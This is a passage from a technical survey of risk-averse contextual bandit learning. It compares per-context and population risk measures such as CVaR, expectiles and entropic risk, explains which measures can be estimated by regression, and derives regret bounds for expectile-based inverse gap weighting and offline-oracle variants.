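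For CVaR the inequality is reversed. The average per-context CVaR is never higher than the population CVaR, because population CVaR uses one threshold for everyone, while per-context CVaR uses the best threshold in each context. The average can be much lower. If 5 percent of contexts have a sure loss of 1 and the rest have a sure loss of 0, the average is 0.05 and the population CVaR at τ = 0.05 is 1. Acciaio and Svindland show that the inequality has the same direction for entropic risk and the mean-variance criterion as for CVaR. For mean-variance, the gap is exactly λ times the variance of the context means.

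They also construct coherent measures that follow neither direction consistently, and the expectile is one such measure. Suppose two contexts are equally likely. In the first, the loss is 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. In the second, it is 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. At q = 0.2, their expectiles are 0.4 and 0.5, which average 0.45, but the population expectile is 0.439.

The regret theorem of Farsang and colleagues does not depend on the false statement, because it concerns only per-context regret. But they reuse the same reasoning to argue that their regret also controls the risk of the learner's randomised choice within a context. The bounds on errors in the distribution give a better argument. If the learner explores with probability $p$, its loss distribution function differs from that of its preferred action by at most $p$. At $p$ = 0.01, exploration can therefore raise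 the expectile at q = 0.2 by at most 0.04, but CVaR at τ = 0.05 by as much as 0.2. A learner that targets a narrow tail must therefore explore much less before the two scores agree.

### Objectives that stay optimal in each context

A manager might optimise a population measure and still want the resulting policy to be the best one in each context. In *Risk-averse Decision Making with Contextual Information*, Tao, Delage and Xu (2025) work out when it is. They consider nested objectives, in which one risk measure scores the losses within each context and a second, which may be the mean, combines those scores across contexts.

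Their main theorem requires the second measure to be strictly monotone, meaning that its value rises whenever the score rises in a set of contexts with positive probability and falls in none. The best policy is then optimal in almost every context and doesn't depend on which strictly monotone measure the manager chose. The mean is strictly monotone, so minimising the average per-context CVaR gives the lowest CVaR in almost every context. CVaR is not strictly monotone, because it ignores contexts outside its tail. Using it across contexts to combine the per-context CVaRs may therefore allow poor decisions in the easier contexts.

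Population CVaR fails for the reason that the steady and variable actions illustrate: its single threshold depends on losses elsewhere. Population entropic risk passes. If $\text{Ent}_\beta(L\mid x)$ is the entropic risk within context $x$, then

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log E_x\Big[e^{\beta\,\text{Ent}_\beta(L\mid x)}\Big]=\frac{1}{\beta}\log E\big[e^{\beta L}\big].$$

Population entropic risk is thus the entropic risk of the per-context scores, so lowering the score in any context lowers the total. If two equally likely contexts have guaranteed losses of 0 and 1, then at β = 5 the average per-context score is 0.5 and the population value is 0.86. The two versions give different numbers but lead to the same actions, so a team that uses entropic risk can often avoid choosing between them.

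The theorem assumes that each context has a unique best decision and that the policy can be any continuous function. Both conditions matter in practice, especially the second. If the policy must be linear or choose the same action in several contexts, reducing risk in one context can increase it in another. The per-context and population versions of entropic risk weight this trade-off differently, so they may no longer lead to the same policy.

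### Can a random choice be better than a fixed one?

Bandit algorithms randomise to learn. Whether the best policy would still randomise after learning is a separate question, which also depends on how a risk measure treats mixtures.

*Risk-sensitive Bandits* (Tatlı, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) studies this without contexts, scoring the pooled outcomes of everything the learner plays. One of its measures is the Gini deviation, which equals $p(1-p)$ for an outcome that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. Two actions with $p$ = 0.4 and $p$ = 0.9 have deviations of 0.24 and 0.09. Playing the first action 80 percent of the time and the second the rest gives an overall probability of 0.5 and a deviation of 0.25, higher than either action alone. The learner then has to estimate the right proportions and keep playing both actions, whereas an ordinary bandit algorithm can gradually stop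 playing the worse one.

These results are for a learner that maximises the measure, so the mixture does better because it is more variable. Someone who wants to minimise the Gini deviation would always play the second action. The direction also matters for CVaR. In a summary restricted to outcomes of 0 and 1, Tatlı and colleagues list CVaR among the measures for which a single action is enough. They define CVaR as the average of the highest outcomes, and their learner maximises it. With other outcomes, a mixture can do better under that convention. The two distributions in the earlier example each have a CVaR of 0.5, but their mixture has a CVaR of 0.625, which is better for a learner that maximises CVaR and worse for one that minimises losses.

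*"Dice"-sion Making under Uncertainty* (Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2019) shows that when the decision maker knows the loss distributions, a fixed choice is optimal if a mixture of two distributions never has lower risk than the better of the two. CVaR, entropic risk and mean-variance meet this condition. So do VaR and the expectile, since the argument for the uniform bound also works with the inequalities reversed. With finitely many contexts and actions, the result extends to population risk, so for each of these measures, some policy that picks one action per context is optimal.

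Coherence alone does not guarantee that a single action is optimal. Suppose risk is scored as the larger of two coherent measures, which is also coherent. The first measure is CVaR at τ = 0.5, and the second is the average of the mean and CVaR at τ = 0.10. An action with a loss of 0 or 0.55 with equal probability scores 0.55 because of the first measure. Another, with a loss of 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, scores 0.55 because of the second. A fair coin toss between them scores 0.48, because each action scores badly on only one of the two measures. Tatlı and colleagues describe the optimality of mixtures as previously unknown, but this is too broad outside bandits, since *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (2012) had already noted that a randomised policy can be strictly better than any fixed one in multi-step problems.

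### Which notion fits which problem?

Per-context risk suits problems in which one person's good outcome can't make up for another's bad one. Farsang and colleagues give the example of software service guarantees, where each context is a customer. A provider that lowers its overall tail by moving slow responses from one customer to another breaks its promise to the second. Averaging the per-context risks doesn't fully protect that customer either, because gains for others can outweigh the harm if the policy class forces a trade-off between customers, so a strict promise needs a limit on the risk in each context.

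Population risk fits when one party bears all the losses or when the target covers everyone, such as a limit on how long the slowest 5 percent of all requests take. An investor who picks a portfolio each morning after seeing economic indicators may reasonably care about the worst days overall, and take more risk in calm markets than in dangerous ones. Health researchers sometimes use population targets too. *Median Optimal Treatment Regimes* argues against them, but *Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) optimises population quantiles of a health outcome for which higher values are better. In one simulated two-stage treatment problem, the rule with the best median raised the median from 2.296 to 2.332 and lowered the mean from 2.356 to 2.282. Rules that targeted lower quantiles also lowered the mean somewhat, but they greatly improved outcomes in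 the lower tail.

Population risk describes the loss in one randomly chosen round, whereas a firm that pays every bill from one account cares about its total exposure, the sum of losses across rounds. Over 1,000 independent rounds, the total loss from action B in the earlier example has a standard deviation of about 6.5. The worst tenth of those totals average about 109, well below A's certain total of 150, so the firm should choose B despite its higher CVaR in a single round. Population risk is a better guide to total exposure when losses tend to occur together, or when one context determines the loss for a whole period.

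Per-context risk also depends on what the learner counts as a context. Suppose a team adds a feature that predicts B's disasters perfectly but keeps playing B every time. Each loss is now certain given its context, so B's per-context CVaR at τ = 0.10 drops from 0.525 to 0.0975, B's mean loss. The same disasters still occur, and B's population CVaR stays at 0.525. A team that compares per-context scores before and after adding features could report an improvement when no outcome has changed.

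## Which risk measures can be estimated by regression?

A learner that minimises per-context risk needs a risk estimate for every action, but it may see each context only once, so it can't compute the risk from a sample of losses in that context. Regression solves this problem for the mean by learning from many contexts together. The same approach works for any risk measure that minimises some expected prediction error, which includes VaR, entropic risk and the expectile. CVaR and the mean-variance criterion don't minimise such an error, but two regressions together can estimate either of them.

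### Matching the error function to the target

Let $S(v,y)$ be the error of predicting $v$ when the loss $L$ equals $y$. With squared error, $S(v,y)=(y-v)^2$, the expected error has derivative $2(v-E[L])$ in $v$, so its minimum is at the mean. A risk measure is elicitable if there is an error function $S$ such that, for every loss distribution under consideration, the risk measure is the unique minimiser of $E[S(v,L)]$ over $v$.

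Asadi and Li (2026), in *Generative Adversarial Regression (GAR)*, explain why this is enough when there are contexts. The average error of a prediction function $v(x)$ is its expected error in each context, averaged over contexts. The best function therefore minimises the expected error in almost every context, and it does so by predicting that context's risk. A model that can only predict one constant for all contexts would instead learn the risk of the pooled losses.

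The error function has to match the quantity being estimated. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the true model and predicted the mean, while another always predicted 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. But the constant forecast had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the median minimises expected absolute error and the median of such a skewed price is far below its mean. Similarly, action B's median loss is 0.05, so a team that switches to absolute error to make training less sensitive to outliers would get a model that predicts 0.05 for B, which doesn't reflect the disasters.

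### Three error functions for the tail

For VaR, the error function is the pinball loss:

$$S(v,y)=(1-\tau)(y-v)_+ +\tau\,(v-y)_+.$$

At τ = 0.10, the pinball loss penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. The expected loss has derivative $\tau P(L<v)-(1-\tau)P(L>v)$. For a continuous distribution, this is zero when $P(L\le v)=1-\tau$, which is the definition of VaR.

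The expectile's error function is the asymmetric squared error from its definition. Setting the derivative of the expected error to zero gives the balance condition. Software and papers often number the levels from the other end. For example, *What is the best risk measure in practice?* uses levels above 1/2 for risk aversion, so q = 0.2 here corresponds to 0.8 there.

For entropic risk, Saux and Maillard (2023), in *Risk-aware linear bandits with convex loss*, list the error function

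$$S(v,y)=v+\frac{e^{\beta(y-v)}-1}{\beta}.$$

The derivative of its expectation is $1-e^{-\beta v}E[e^{\beta L}]$. This is zero when $e^{\beta v}=E[e^{\beta L}]$, and taking logarithms gives $v=\frac{1}{\beta}\log E[e^{\beta L}]$.

A measure can have more than one error function. Ince, Moresco and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constructing elicitable risk measures* that squared error also works for entropic risk if the regression predicts $e^{\beta L}$ instead of $L$, and the user then takes the logarithm of the prediction and divides by β. For B at β = 5, the targets are 1.28 and 148.4, the prediction converges to their mean of 8.64, and the conversion gives the correct score of 0.431. Any least-squares software can do this, but after the conversion, the same prediction error changes the score more where the risk is low. A prediction that is too high by 0.5 raises the score by 0.07 in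 a context where the true risk is 0.05, but by only 0.002 where it is 0.8.

Estimating an expectile takes more computation than estimating a mean. For linear models, ordinary least squares has a closed-form solution that a bandit algorithm can update quickly after each round. Asymmetric least squares, which estimates the expectile, has no closed-form solution. In a test over 1,500 rounds, Saux and Maillard's standard linear bandit took 37 seconds per run, while their expectile version, which solved the regression afresh each round, took 815 seconds. A version that took periodic gradient steps needed 60 seconds but had slightly more regret. Farsang and colleagues report no computational overhead from the expectile, since their online regression updates its model after each loss anyway.

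### Why CVaR and variance have no error function

Suppose an elicitable measure gives two loss distributions the same value $v$. Then $v$ minimises the expected error under both. The expected error under a mixture of the two is a weighted average of their expected errors, so $v$ minimises that as well, and the mixture must also have the value $v$. This test, which goes back to Osband's 1985 work, is Ziegel's main tool in *Coherence and elicitability*.

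CVaR fails the test because, in an earlier example, two distributions each had a CVaR of 0.5 but their even mixture had a CVaR of 0.625. Variance also fails, since sure losses of 0 and 1 both have variance 0 but their even mixture has variance 0.25. The mean-variance criterion fails whenever two distributions have the same score but different means, because mixing them adds λ times the variance of those means to the score. A larger model or more data can't help, since the argument rules out every error function.

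Gneiting proved that CVaR is not elicitable on any class that includes all distributions over finitely many values. It can be elicitable on a narrow enough class. For example, if the learner already knows the distribution of the noise around each mean, as in the main theorem of Dey and colleagues, CVaR is the mean plus a known constant, so minimizing squared error is enough to estimate it.

Passing the mixture test doesn't guarantee that an error function exists. The worst possible loss, which Galichet and colleagues use in their regret analysis, is a counterexample. It passes the test because if two distributions have the same maximum, so does their mixture. But suppose some error function $S$ elicited it. For a sure loss of 0, predicting 0 must give a lower error than predicting 1, so $S(0,0)<S(1,0)$. For a loss that is 1 with probability $p>0$ and otherwise 0, predicting 1 must give the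 lower expected error, however small $p$ is. Letting $p$ shrink to zero gives $S(1,0)\le S(0,0)$, which contradicts the first inequality.

As noted earlier, Ziegel showed that the only coherent measures left are the expectiles. Her proof starts with losses that take two values, $x$ and a larger value $y$. Translation and positive homogeneity force any coherent measure to score such a loss as $x+(y-x)\,w(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of $y$ and $w$ is some function. The mixture test then leaves only one possible form for $w$,

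$$w(p)=\frac{p}{p+C(1-p)},$$

with a single constant $C$ between 0 and 1. Setting $C=q/(1-q)$ gives the expectile.

The theorem excludes CVaR, but *Coherence and elicitability* also shows how close the expectile is to it. Each tail fraction has a particular weighted average of the mean and the CVaR at that fraction, and the expectile is the highest of these averages. For B at q = 0.2, the highest average is at τ = 0.05, with 13 percent of the weight on CVaR and 87 percent on the mean, which gives the same 0.215 as before. Someone who uses the expectile instead of CVaR because CVaR has no error function is therefore still minimising a CVaR term, but its weight is modest and its tail fraction changes with the loss distribution.

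### What else is elicitable?

More risk measures can be estimated by regression if coherence is not required. Ince and colleagues report a result of Bellini and Bignozzi that every elicitable measure satisfying the weaker convexity axiom is a shortfall risk measure. This is the smallest number $v$ for which $E[l(L-v)]\le 0$, where $l$ is an increasing function that is negative below zero and positive above it. For entropic risk, $l(z)=e^{\beta z}-1$. For the expectile, $l$ is linear on each side of zero, with slope $1-q$ above and $q$ below. In each case, integrating $l$ from 0 to $y-v$ gives the error function for the regression. As described earlier, the same conditions also ensure that low risk in every context implies low population risk.

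A decision maker could therefore start from $l$, which describes how bad it is for a loss to exceed the score by a given amount, and derive both a risk measure and the regression that estimates it. Ince and colleagues offer a more general method, in which the error function multiplies a penalty for the distance between prediction and loss by a factor that depends on whether the prediction is too high or too low. They identify which choices make the resulting measure monotone, convex or positively homogeneous.

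They also use the recipe to define a new class of measures, which turns out to be a poor choice for controlling disasters. If φ is the distance penalty and Λ a level that may vary with the prediction, differentiating their error function gives the condition

$$E\big[\varphi'(v-L)\,\mathbf{1}\{L<v\}\big]=\Lambda(v).$$

Only losses below $v$ appear on the left-hand side, so, as with VaR, the losses above $v$ could double in size without changing $v$. An elicitable measure is easy to estimate, but its first-order condition must still depend on the outcomes the user cares about.

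### Two regressions for CVaR

Variance is the lowest value of $E[(L-v)^2]$ over $v$, and CVaR is the lowest value of the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression $c+E[(L-c)_+]/\tau$ over $c$. A regression that minimizes either expression estimates the $v$ or $c$ at which the minimum occurs, which is the mean or the VaR, rather than the minimum value. Saux and Maillard note that variance can still be elicited jointly with the mean, and CVaR jointly with VaR.

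Variance needs little extra work. One squared-error regression predicts the loss and another predicts the squared loss, and subtracting the square of the first prediction from the second gives the variance. CVaR can be estimated in a similar way. The first regression fits a threshold $c(x)$ with the pinball loss. The second uses squared error to predict

$$Z=c(x)+\frac{(y-c(x))_+}{\tau},$$

whose mean within a context is the CVaR if the threshold is right.

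A wrong threshold can only raise the mean of $Z$, because CVaR is the minimum of that mean over thresholds. Since τ times $(Z-y)$ is the pinball loss, a threshold whose expected pinball loss is ε above the minimum makes the CVaR estimate too high by ε/τ. For smooth distributions, small threshold errors have little effect. When losses are uniform between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.10, a threshold that is off by 0.01 raises the estimate by 0.0005. For B, which has a jump at 0.05, the direction of the error matters. A threshold of 0.06 gives 0.53 instead of 0.525, but a threshold of 0.04 gives 0.615, because every ordinary loss then exceeds the threshold and the formula multiplies the excess by ten.

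The second regression is also harder than the first. With the right threshold for B, $Z$ is 0.05 in an ordinary round and 9.55 in a disaster. The correct estimate is its mean, 0.525, but the actual estimate depends heavily on how many disasters the data happen to contain.

The alternative is a single error function for both numbers. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that VaR and CVaR are jointly elicitable under mild conditions, and described a whole family of error functions for the pair. A simple member of the family, which Saux and Maillard list for rewards, becomes for losses between 0 and 1

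$$S(v,e,y)=(1+\tau-e)\Big(v+\frac{(y-v)_+}{\tau}\Big)+\frac{e^2}{2},$$

where $v$ is the prediction for VaR and $e$ the prediction for CVaR. The first factor is always positive, so whatever $e$ is, the best $v$ minimises the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression and is the VaR. The derivative with respect to $e$ is then $e$ minus the CVaR, which is zero at the right answer.

The joint function is convenient for a neural network with two outputs, but it isn't convex in $v$ and $e$ together, so guarantees for convex regression don't apply. Asadi and Li use another member of the family to train a generator of market scenarios on S&P 500 data. They also replace the function's abrupt switch at the threshold with a smooth curve so gradient training is stable.

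Finding a good policy may not require estimating CVaR for each action. The algorithm in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions* (Han, Liu and Yu, 2025) minimises over the policy and the auxiliary number $c$ together, which is valid because the order of two minimisations doesn't matter. The method covers variance, CVaR and Ahmadi-Javid's EVaR, none of which is elicitable alone. Han and colleagues test it on simulated statistical arbitrage, a trading strategy of betting that price gaps will close. But it uses one $c$ for the whole distribution of total costs, so it is a method for population risk.

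### How much does a small prediction error matter?

A regression trained on finite data never reaches the exact minimum of the expected error, so its prediction can differ from the true risk. When the expected error is nearly minimal, the size of this possible difference depends on the curvature of the error function, its second derivative in $v$. The regret guarantee for the expectile relies on this curvature.

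The expectile's error function has curvature $2(1-q)$ when the loss is above the prediction and $2q$ when it is below, so the curvature is never less than $2\min(q,1-q)$. As a result, a prediction that misses the expectile by $d$ has an expected error at least $\min(q,1-q)\,d^2$ above the minimum, a bound that Farsang and colleagues use. Greater risk aversion, which means a smaller q, makes the function flatter and the expectile harder to learn. If a regression comes within 0.002 of the minimum, its prediction is off by at most 0.10 at q = 0.2, but it could be off by 0.45 at q = 0.01.

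The ratio of an error function's highest curvature to its lowest is a fairer comparison than curvature alone, because multiplying the function by ten also multiplies its curvature by ten without making anything easier to learn. For the expectile, this ratio is $(1-q)/q$, which is 4 at q = 0.2. The same constant limits how much an error in the distribution can change the score.

For entropic risk, the curvature is $\beta e^{\beta(y-v)}$. When losses and predictions lie between 0 and 1, its minimum is $\beta e^{-\beta}$, which is 0.37 at β = 1 and 0.034 at β = 5, and keeps shrinking as β grows. The ratio of the maximum curvature to the minimum is $e^{2\beta}$, about 7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 5.

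These figures are too pessimistic about the expected error. Its excess over the minimum is $d+(e^{-\beta d}-1)/\beta$, where $d$ is the gap between the prediction and the true entropic risk. At β = 5 this is at least $0.8\,d^2$, whereas the curvature floor guarantees only $0.017\,d^2$. The difficulty at high β comes mainly from the size of individual errors. Predicting 0 when the loss is 1 gives an error of 29 at β = 5, so a few such errors can dominate the fit.

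The pinball loss consists of two straight lines that meet at a kink. Averaging over a continuous loss distribution smooths the kink and gives the expected loss a curvature equal to the probability density at $v$. Where that density is zero, the expected loss is a straight line. For B at τ = 0.051, the VaR is 0.05, but a prediction of 1.0 has an expected pinball loss only 0.00095 higher. A regression could therefore come very close to the minimum expected loss while its VaR estimate is wrong by almost the entire range of losses. Saux and Maillard leave quantiles out of their analysis for this reason, and Farsang and colleagues reject both VaR and CVaR because neither has an error function with guaranteed curvature.

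That objection is weaker for CVaR, because where the pinball loss is too flat to locate the threshold, the threshold's exact position has little effect on CVaR. In the same example, using 1.0 as the threshold instead of 0.05 raises the CVaR estimate from 0.981 to 1.0, an increase of 0.00095/0.051, or about 0.019.

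## How does a risk estimate become a policy that explores?

An expectile regression predicts the risk of every action. To explore, the learner needs a rule that turns these predictions into probabilities of choosing each action. Farsang and colleagues take this rule from SquareCB, Foster and Rakhlin's algorithm for mean losses, and replace its squared error with the expectile's error function.

### One round of the algorithm

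With $K$ actions, each round has five steps:

1. The learner sees the context $x$ and gets a predicted risk $\hat f(x,a)$ for each action from the regression oracle.
2. It finds the action $b$ with the lowest predicted risk.
3. It gives every other action the probability

$$p(a)=\frac{1}{K+\gamma\,\big(\hat f(x,a)-\hat f(x,b)\big)}$$

and gives $b$ the rest.

4. It draws an action from these probabilities and observes the loss.
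5. It passes the context, action and loss to the oracle, which updates its model.

The rule in step 3 is inverse gap weighting, which Abe and Long introduced in 1999 for linear predictions. The constant γ is the gap weight, and a larger γ means less exploration.

Suppose three actions have predicted risks of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.45, and γ is 100. The action at 0.20 has a gap of 0.05, so its probability is 1/(3 + 5) = 0.125. The action at 0.45 has a gap of 0.30, so its probability is 1/(3 + 30), or about 0.030. That leaves about 0.845 for the action at 0.15. If the predictions are right, exploration adds 0.125 × 0.05 + 0.030 × 0.30 ≈ 0.015 to the average risk of the chosen action. Splitting the same total probability evenly between the two riskier actions would add 0.027.

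Risk aversion enters mainly in step 5. Suppose q = 0.2 and the learner plays the action with a predicted risk of 0.15. A loss of 1.0 then pulls the prediction up 34 times as hard as a loss of 0.05 pulls it down. With ordinary squared error, it would pull only 8.5 times as hard.

Inverse gap weighting gives every action some chance of being played. With γ = 100, even an action whose predicted risk exceeds the best action's by 1, the maximum gap, is played with probability 1/103, or about 97 times in 10,000 rounds. The regret guarantee accounts for these plays but does not prevent them. If playing some action even once would be unacceptable, the team has to remove it before learning starts.

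### From prediction errors to regret

Suppose the action with a predicted risk of 0.45 has a true risk of only 0.05, and the other two predictions are right. The learner's regret in this round is 0.845 × 0.10 + 0.125 × 0.15 ≈ 0.103, because it usually plays one of the two riskier actions. It still plays the best action about once in 33 rounds, and each play produces evidence that the oracle's prediction is wrong. The regret proof shows that the learner's regret can stay high only if the oracle keeps making large errors on the actions played.

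The proof begins with the curvature of the expectile's error function. Write θ for min(q, 1 − q). As shown earlier, a prediction that misses the true expectile by $d$ has an expected error at least θ$d^2$ above the minimum. Let $R$ be a bound on how far the oracle's total error can exceed that of the true risk function $f^*$, and let $S$ be the expected total of the squared differences between predicted and true risk for the actions played. Then

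$$S\le \frac{R}{\theta}.$$

Foster and Rakhlin had already remarked that any error function with enough curvature, not just squared error, leads to a bound of this kind.

The next step limits the regret in a single round. Whatever the true risks are, inverse gap weighting guarantees that

$$\text{regret in the round}\le\frac{2K}{\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{4}\,E\big[(\hat f(x,a)-f^*(x,a))^2\big],$$

where the expectation is over the learner's random choice of action. To see why, let $a^*$ be the action with the lowest true risk, $\Delta(a)$ the predicted gap between action $a$ and the predicted best, and $e(a)$ the predicted risk of $a$ minus its true risk. The regret in the round is exactly

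$$\sum_a p(a)\Delta(a)\;-\;\Delta(a^*)\;+\;\Big[e(a^*)-\sum_a p(a)e(a)\Big].$$

The first sum is the predicted regret from exploring. Each action other than $b$ contributes $\Delta/(K+\gamma\Delta)$, which is less than $1/\gamma$, so the sum is below $(K-1)/\gamma$.

The bracket contains the prediction errors. The worst case is a large error on $a^*$ when the learner rarely plays it, because the oracle then gets little evidence about that error. Completing the square shows that the bracket is at most

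$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\sum_a p(a)e(a)^2+\frac{1}{\gamma}\Big(\frac{1}{p(a^*)}-1\Big).$$

If $a^*$ is not the predicted best, then $1/p(a^*)$ equals $K+\gamma\Delta(a^*)$, so the last term is $(K-1)/\gamma+\Delta(a^*)$. The $\Delta(a^*)$ cancels the one subtracted in the regret formula. This cancellation is why the probabilities should fall in inverse proportion to the gap. Trying an action that looks worse is expected to add more regret, so the learner should try it proportionally less often. If $a^*$ is the predicted best, its gap is zero and its probability is at least $1/K$, which gives the same bound.

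In the example, the bound is 0.06 + 25 × 0.030 × 0.40² ≈ 0.18, and the actual regret is 0.103. Foster and Rakhlin also prove that no way of choosing probabilities can reduce the constant term below $(1-1/K)/\gamma$ in the worst case. The rule therefore has the best possible dependence on $\gamma$, although the constant term in its bound is about $K$ times this lower bound.

Adding up the rounds gives a total regret of at most $2KT/\gamma+\gamma S/4$. A small γ makes the first term large because the learner explores too much, and a large γ makes the second term large because errors persist. The best choice is $\gamma=\sqrt{8KT/S}$, which gives

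$$\text{expected regret}\le\sqrt{2KTS}\le\sqrt{\frac{2KTR}{\theta}}.$$

In practice, nobody knows $S$ in advance, so the learner uses the upper bound $R/\theta$ or the team tunes γ by trial.

### How much does risk aversion add to the regret?

The theorem that Farsang and colleagues print has regret of order

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\sqrt{KTR},$$

with 1/θ outside the square root where the derivation above has 1/√θ. Their appendix explains the difference. The bound there is

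$$\frac{1}{\theta}\sqrt{3KT\big(4+3\theta(1+R)\big)}.$$

Since $R$ appears multiplied by θ, its contribution is of order $\sqrt{KTR/\theta}$, as in the derivation. Only the constant 4 keeps the full factor of 1/θ. This constant comes from a lemma that allows for the oracle's observed errors in one run being smaller than their expected values. A bound on regret averaged over many runs does not require this allowance, because the observed and expected totals have the same average. The printed theorem is correct when $R$ is at least a constant, but it is looser than necessary.

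$R$ may also depend on θ. For a class of $N$ functions, Farsang and colleagues give a bound on $R$ of order $(\log N)/\theta$. With this bound, regret would grow like $\theta^{-3/2}$ under the printed theorem and like $1/\theta$ under the appendix's formula.

A further calculation, which is not in their paper, removes more of this dependence. The standard method for finite classes averages the functions' predictions, with more weight on functions that have done well. Its regret depends on the largest ratio of squared slope to curvature in the error function. For the expectile, the side with low curvature also has a gentle slope, so with q at most one half this ratio never exceeds $2(1-q)$. It follows that $R$ is at most $2(1-q)\log N$, and

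$$\text{expected regret}\le 2\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}\,KT\log N}.$$

By this bound, moving from the mean to q = 0.2 doubles the regret, and moving to q = 0.05 multiplies it by about 4.4.

With three actions, 10,000 rounds, 20 candidate functions and q = 0.2, the best gap weight γ under this bound is 100, the value in the worked example. The bound on total regret is then about 1,200, or 0.12 per round. The two best actions in the example differ by only 0.05, so the guarantee alone doesn't ensure that the learner usually picks the best one. After a million rounds, with γ raised to 1,000, the bound falls to 0.012 per round.

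Farsang and colleagues also mention a variant whose regret shrinks when the best achievable risk is close to zero. They left it out because they doubted that anyone would need risk aversion in such a problem. The earlier bound on expectiles supports this view. If some action has an expectile of 0.01 at q = 0.2, its mean loss is at most 0.01, so the lowest mean loss of any action is also at most 0.01. The action with that lowest mean has an expectile of at most four times its mean, and therefore at most 0.04, so minimising the mean already controls the risk fairly well.

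### Do quantiles and entropic risk fit the same proof?

Farsang and colleagues reject VaR and CVaR because neither is guaranteed to have the curvature the proof needs. They note that both can be computed from expectiles, but only by taking differences between expectiles, which loses that curvature.

For VaR, this is too strict. The proof needs curvature only in the expected error, and the expected pinball loss has it wherever the losses have positive density. Suppose every action's loss in every context has a density of at least $c$ within a distance $r$ of the VaR. A short calculation then shows that a prediction off by $d$ has an expected pinball loss at least

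$$\frac{cr}{2}\,d^2$$

above the minimum. The rest of the proof goes through with $cr/2$ in place of θ. For losses spread evenly between 0 and 1, the excess is exactly $d^2/2$, so VaR has as much curvature as the mean.

The condition is harder to meet in the tail. Losses above the VaR have a total probability of τ, so $cr$ can't exceed τ unless the VaR is within $r$ of the maximum loss. At τ = 0.05, the substitute for θ is therefore at most 0.025. Action B from the earlier examples has no density, so it doesn't meet the condition.

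The oracle's regret is also a problem, because for a finite class the usual guarantee for the pinball loss on arbitrary sequences is of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$ instead of $\log N$. The bandit's regret would then grow like $T^{3/4}$. An oracle designed to use the density condition could have lower regret. None of this helps with CVaR, because CVaR has no error function of its own.

Entropic risk has an error function with curvature, so the same steps yield a bound, although Farsang and colleagues do not derive one. For losses and predictions between 0 and 1, θ is replaced by

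$$1-\frac{1-e^{-\beta}}{\beta},$$

which is 0.37 at β = 1 and 0.80 at β = 5. This part of the bound improves as risk aversion increases, but the oracle's part gets much worse. For a finite class, the averaging method gives

$$R\le\frac{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}-2}{\beta}\,\log N,$$

or about 1.1 log N at β = 1 and 29 log N at β = 5. Putting the two parts together, the regret bound is 1.2 times that of the mean at β = 1, 4.3 times at β = 5, and 35 times at β = 10. It eventually grows like $e^{\beta/2}$. Entropic risk is therefore practical for moderate β, but a team that needs strong protection would require a very long run before the guarantee meant anything.

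### When there are too many actions to try

A regret bound proportional to √K is useless if the action is a price or a dosage that can take any value in a range. Farsang and colleagues handle this case with a less demanding benchmark called smoothed regret. It compares the learner with the best way of spreading choices over a region of a certain size, rather than with the best single action.

The designer picks a reference distribution μ over the actions, such as a uniform distribution over prices, and a number $h$ between 0 and 1. The benchmark is the lowest average risk of any distribution whose density is at most $1/h$ times that of μ. If μ is uniform over prices and $h$ = 0.05, this is the average risk of the best 5 percent of prices. The earlier regret bound holds with $1/h$ in place of $K$. A finite set of $K$ actions is the special case in which μ is uniform and $h=1/K$.

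Each round is still cheap. The learner draws a candidate action $a$ from μ and plays it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma h\max\big(0,\hat f(x,a)-\hat f(x,\hat a)\big)},$$

where $\hat a$ is an action with a low predicted risk. Otherwise, it plays $\hat a$. The learner doesn't need to find the exact minimum of its predictions, which can be difficult for a neural network. The proof allows $\hat a$ to be the best of about γ actions drawn at random from μ, so with γ = 100 the learner compares roughly a hundred prices.

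A learner can have low smoothed regret and still miss the best actions. If only 1 percent of prices have low risk, a benchmark with $h$ = 0.05 averages them with much worse prices, and a learner can match that benchmark without reliably using the good ones. Setting $h$ to 0.01 fixes this but multiplies the regret bound by √5, or about 2.2. The benchmark also averages the risks of individual actions, so it does not directly measure the risk of the learner's mixed loss distribution.

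### Training on batches of past data

SquareCB needs an online regression oracle, which receives one example at a time and must predict well on any sequence of examples. This requirement is strong because the learner's predictions affect which actions it plays and therefore which examples the oracle sees next. Efficient online methods with guarantees exist for linear models and some other classes. For a general finite class, the standard method has to keep a weight for every function, which is impractical if there are billions.

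Most machine learning uses offline regression instead, which fits a model to a batch of independent examples. Foster and Rakhlin left open whether this is enough for optimal regret. Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020), in *Bypassing the Monster*, proved that it is enough when contexts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Their algorithm, FALCON, divides the rounds into epochs. It keeps the model and gap weight fixed within each epoch, then refits the model and usually raises the gap weight before the next epoch.

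Each model is trained on data collected by an earlier policy, which may have rarely played the actions that now matter. Inverse gap weighting limits this problem by playing an action with predicted gap Δ with probability at least $1/(K+\gamma\Delta)$, so the data are scarcest for actions that the previous model predicted to be bad. Simchi-Levi and Xu show by induction over epochs that these data are sufficient, and their algorithm's regret has the same order, $\sqrt{KT\log N}$, up to small logarithmic factors.

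If the epochs double in length, a million rounds require only about twenty refits. If the learner knows the total number of rounds in advance, four are enough, after about 2,000, 63,000, 356,000 and 843,000 rounds. FALCON also doesn't need the losses until the end of each epoch, which suits medical trials and other settings where outcomes arrive late.

Simchi-Levi and Xu study mean rewards, but the argument extends to expectiles. The only property of the regression that their proof uses is the average squared distance between its predictions and the true function, and they note that any error function with guaranteed curvature can bound that distance. For an expectile regression, the squared distance is at most 1/θ times its excess error. An offline expectile regression can therefore replace the online oracle, and the regret bound again grows with 1/√θ. This bound applies to the average of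 the per-context expectiles. Farsang and colleagues suggest that offline regression might also lead to a guarantee for population risk, but that would need a further argument.

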